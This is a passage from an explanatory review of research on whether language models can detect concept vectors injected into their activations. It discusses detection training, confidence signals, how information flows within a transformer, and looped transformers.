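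The largest Gemma model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, whereas the other models use all of theirs. The rise from 90% to 95% therefore came with a change in design as well as size, and with little or no increase in computation per token.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave two Qwen models a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. They measured 88.6% accuracy in the model with 72 billion parameters and 69.6% in the one with 32 billion. But the smaller model was specialised for programming, so the two differed in training as well as size.

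### Training a model to report injections

Training a model to detect injections leaves its size and basic design almost unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters this way. They adjusted a small set of added weights using 500 concepts, then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Right concept named after training |
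|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |

None of the trained models reported an injection on trials without one. Training made a much larger difference than size. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model detected fewer injections than the 8-billion one. After the same training, the larger model in each family detected more, but the two Qwen models were equally good at naming concepts, and the 9-billion Gemma model was better than the 70-billion Llama model at both detection and naming. The large gap between the Llama models is uncertain, because in a separate test of injections at different depths, the smaller one detected 88% of injections at about the same depth as in the main test.

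*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also trained the Llama models, using localisation with ten sentences. The smallest model improved most.

| Parameters | Average accuracy before training | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Training reversed the order of the three models. This result shows that a model with 1 billion parameters can learn to locate a disturbance in its own activations. It doesn't show that being small is an advantage, because the training settings may have happened to suit the smallest model.

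The paper also reports that the skill transferred to the strength comparison, which the models had not practised. Under the training that helped most, the smallest model's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model went from usually picking the weaker injection to performing at about chance. Its score at the most favourable setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer but may apply to only a few settings.

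### A monitor or a narrow detector

A model trained to report injected vectors may have gained a general way of monitoring its activations, or it may only have learned to recognise the kind of vector used in training. Singh and colleagues excluded specially trained models from their experiments because training can add a mechanism that works only for the task.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found results that mostly suggest a narrow detector. They computed concept vectors by several other methods, scaled them to the length of the training vectors, and measured how closely the directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Gemma 2 9B detected about 90% or more of the injections when the similarity was at least 0.8, and 0% to 9% when it was below 0.3. Training had included random vectors that the model was supposed to ignore, which may explain why it ignored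 random noise but not why it missed concept vectors from other methods.

The smallest Llama model showed a similar limitation. It averaged 28.2% across the tested layers when the researchers always injected at the same layer during training, and 60.6% when they varied the layer. Training with random vectors instead of concepts raised its score only to 14.9%.

Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. After detection training, the models gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often, partly because untrained models often produced nonsense under strong injections, whereas trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Still, a signal that a model can report but that doesn't influence its answer is of limited use for correcting mistakes.

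The training could also damage general ability. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The localisation training did much less damage, so learning to report injections need not cause such a large loss.

The trained detector seems to rely partly on processing that existed before training. In Gemma 2 9B, later layers gradually turned different injected vectors towards a shared direction. A linear formula predicted the result about as well before training (0.79 similarity to the actual result) as after it (0.83). But the direction predicted from the untrained model did not trigger a detection in the trained one. Training may therefore have redirected an existing process towards the report. This fits the evidence in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that a fixed bias vector can reveal detections a model doesn't normally report.

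A better test of whether training creates a monitor would be to train a model to recognise injected vectors and then measure its confidence in ordinary answers. If its metacognitive efficiency rose without any training on confidence, the model would have learned something more general than recognising those vectors.

### Where information can travel in a transformer

Training can teach a model to use only the signals that its architecture lets it reach. In a transformer with 60 layers, the result of layer 40 for the tenth token of a text passes up to layers 41 to 60. The program also stores information from each layer in a cache, so layers 41 to 60 can use that result when they process later tokens, but layers 1 to 40 can't. No layer comes after layer 60, so its result can influence later processing only through the token that the program picks, which joins the text and enters at layer 1.

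Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, use a story to show how this can cause trouble. In the story, a man takes out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first recommended footwear for a river bank. When asked whether the man would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely, without detecting that it had changed the meaning of "bank".

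Mozer and colleagues connect this kind of mistake with experiments on Gemma 2 9B, in which the model settled on the right meaning of an ambiguous word only in its deeper layers. The early layers could not use that result when they processed the next words, so they might still associate "bank" with money. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but their early layers still cannot use results from deeper ones.

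To detect an error, a system needs a record of what it did. Unless the error was a slip, the system also needs information that did not determine its choice. A transformer has no record of its choice during the pass that produces it, because the program picks the token only after the last layer. On the next pass, the token is part of the text and every layer can use it. The new pass can also attend to the question in light of the answer, and its upper layers can use what lower layers computed earlier. A standard transformer can therefore meet both requirements one token later, without recurrent connections.

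However, the second pass may not be very independent of the first, because both use the same parameters and the same question. If training has taught the model a false fact, the second pass is likely to agree with the first.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a second look in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. Activations at the line break can't depend on the request, because a transformer can't look ahead in the text. If they contain a confidence signal, the model must have computed it before processing the request.

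When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a question on which the model was unsure, its confidence rating for the current answer fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another question on which the model was confident had a smaller effect. The same changes one token later had almost no effect. Blocking attention between parts of the text suggested that the model collects information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when giving a rating.

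The stored signal also predicted the rating better than the answer's token probabilities alone. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of the answer, closer to a second-order account than a first-order one. But the signal could be a better summary of the same evidence that produced the answer. To show that it is partly independent, researchers would need cases where it reveals errors that this evidence could not.

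The researchers pasted the answer into the prompt, but this doesn't change how the model processes it, because a transformer computes the same activations for the same text whoever wrote it. Fleming and Daw's comparison of second-order monitoring to rating someone else's answer is almost literally true of a transformer, since it would evaluate an identical answer from another writer in the same way.

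Language models also store conclusions other than confidence for later use. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes models that read the status of an order, work out whether to allow a request, and store the decision at a later punctuation mark or line break. Later layers then retrieve the decision instead of working it out again. The confidence signal may use the same general mechanism, so its existence doesn't show that the model has a special circuit for monitoring itself.

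Information about injections also passes from earlier layers to later ones. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made their injections in layers 21 to 42, and signs of detection appeared only from about layer 48.

### Whether a single pass is enough

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a single pass can't support "true introspection", which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation, including its simulation of itself, to any depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass with limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰, a class that a certain kind of circuit can compute in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single pass can't keep repeating a self-simulation until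 it reaches a stable result.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer repeat a process many times. Zhang and colleagues accept that this partly avoids the limit, but object that the model then works on its own text rather than on a simulation of how its weights operate.

Their argument concerns what a program would need to keep improving itself without outside help, which is a much stronger ability than self-monitoring. Such a program might well need a detailed model of its own workings, but a system needs far less to detect a wrong answer. In the drifting-dots example, one additional number and a record of the choice were enough. Even the self-improving program that Zhang and colleagues construct simulates itself for only a limited number of steps.

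Singh and colleagues set a strict standard for introspection, but they don't require unlimited self-simulation. They compare a system with second-order representations to a computer program that can both use the values in its memory and obtain descriptions of them. A program can do this without running a complete copy of itself.

Zou and colleagues found that ordinary transformers have a limited ability to locate injections in a single pass. The detection took only one pass because the researchers read each answer from the model's scores for the first output token, before it had written anything. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this result, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance. The attention heads that helped select a position attended mainly to the token just after the injection, which is consistent with how later tokens pick up information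 from earlier ones.

The limit on depth matters more for checking difficult answers. Verifying a long calculation may take as many successive steps as doing it, so a model that has to rate its answer immediately may run out of layers. It can write out the check instead, but it must then use what it wrote. Mozer and colleagues describe a number-guessing game in which Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its written reasoning. When the player guessed 42, the model replied that the number was lower.

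### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. Its information flow is closer to that of a deeper stack with repeated weights than to the recurrence in a brain, although the result of a late layer does return to an early one. Mozer and colleagues point out that what the model works out in its last loop for one token still can't reach the first loop for the next. That would require a connection from the deep layers of one token to the shallow layers of the next. Models with such a connection are slower to train because they can't process all the tokens in a text at once.

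Looped models are still useful for testing whether repeated processing improves self-monitoring, because researchers can change the number of loops without adding parameters. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested versions of Ouro, a family of looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and one to eight loops. They injected 50 concepts at different loops and subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate.

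The models generally detected injections more often with more loops. Detection was also more frequent for injections near the last loop, but accuracy in naming the concept improved only for injections in the last loop itself. If repeated processing helped the models examine their earlier states, an early injection should have become easier to identify as the loops continued.

A simpler explanation for the success in the last loop is that an injection close to the output can push the model directly towards writing the concept's name, as the continuing injections that Lederman and Mahowald studied in standard transformers seemed to do.

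Chen and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether maths solutions were correct and whether replies were safe. The models' written judgements became more accurate with more loops, but a simple classifier that read their activations became slightly less accurate. The gap between the two therefore narrowed partly because the activations became less informative. Another model had written the maths solutions, so this experiment tested checking in general more than self-monitoring.

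The comparison keeps the parameters fixed but varies the amount of computation. Ouro was also trained with four loops, so the results with five to eight loops show how it behaves when run for more loops than in training.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares the larger Ouro model with Huginn, another looped model, and Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer. Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, repeated its four-layer core 16 times in this experiment. The researchers estimated which directions in each model's activations make it more likely to produce a particular word, then used these directions to insert or replace concepts.

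An injected concept that the model was not already using became Ouro's top answer in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts ranked among the top 100 possible words, and in Qwen the highest rank was 173rd. Neither looping nor Qwen's greater size was therefore enough for a model to identify the injected concept.

Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which rewarded predicting the next word from the activations at the end of every loop, while Huginn's rewarded only the final output. But this explanation rests on three models that also differ in size, data and design. The test also measured whether an injected word reached the output, which is closer to naming a concept than to noticing a disturbance. Qwen's failure is therefore compatible with the evidence that standard transformers can detect injections.

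Huginn did best on a different test, in which Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model was about to report. The replacement appeared among Huginn's top five answers in 98% of cases, compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. A model can therefore be very good at expressing a concept it is already processing and still fail to report one introduced from outside.

Repeated processing can also undo a disturbance without any report of it. Wang and Reid changed a concept that Ouro was using to work out an answer. When they made the change only in the second loop, the final answer changed in 21% of trials. When they maintained it through loops two to four, the final answer changed in 38%. When a change in the second loop failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the last loop as the original answer returned to first. The later loops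 seem to have worked out the original answer again from the text. This resembles the fast corrections that people make without noticing an error, although Wang and Reid leave open whether it helps the model or just repeats work.

Recurrence does not necessarily provide a lasting record either. In Huginn, an answer that appeared after two or three rounds remained readable through all 16. But Huginn receives the original input again in every round. When Wang and Reid cut off this input, the answer disappeared within one round, which showed that Huginn had been recomputing the answer rather than storing it.

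### The missing experiment

The cleanest comparisons so far are between the same model before and after training, and they show that training can greatly improve reports of injections at a fixed size. The loop experiments with Ouro are also fairly clean for models trained to loop, but they vary the amount of repeated processing rather than comparing feedback with no feedback. Size comparisons are weaker because the models often differ in training or design. No comparison yet isolates recurrence that carries a result from late layers back to the early layers for the next token.

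To isolate the effect of a feedback connection, researchers would need to train two models on the same data, with the same post-training, and give only one of them the connection. They would also have to match both size and computation, which is difficult with looped models. A 48-layer model that runs its layers four times does 192 layers of processing. A standard model with the same number of parameters does only a quarter as much, while one with 192 separate layers has about four times as many parameters. A fair test of looping would need both standard models as controls.

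*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) trained several looped versions of a language model and a non-looped control. The control and the versions that averaged 8 or 32 passes used the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), but the versions that averaged 2 or 4 used a different one. The 8-pass version would therefore be a better match for the control than the 2- or 4-pass versions. Comparing these models could help test whether repeated processing affects self-monitoring, but not whether feedback from one token to the next does.

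The tests should include ordinary mistakes as well as injected concepts. Researchers could adjust the difficulty until both models answered 75% of two-choice questions correctly, then compare their metacognitive efficiency. They could also measure how often each model rejected its own wrong answers before writing any further reasoning. If the model with feedback did better on both measures, recurrence would have improved its self-monitoring, not just its answers. If the two did equally well, the cache and the written text would be enough for this kind of monitoring, at least at the size tested.
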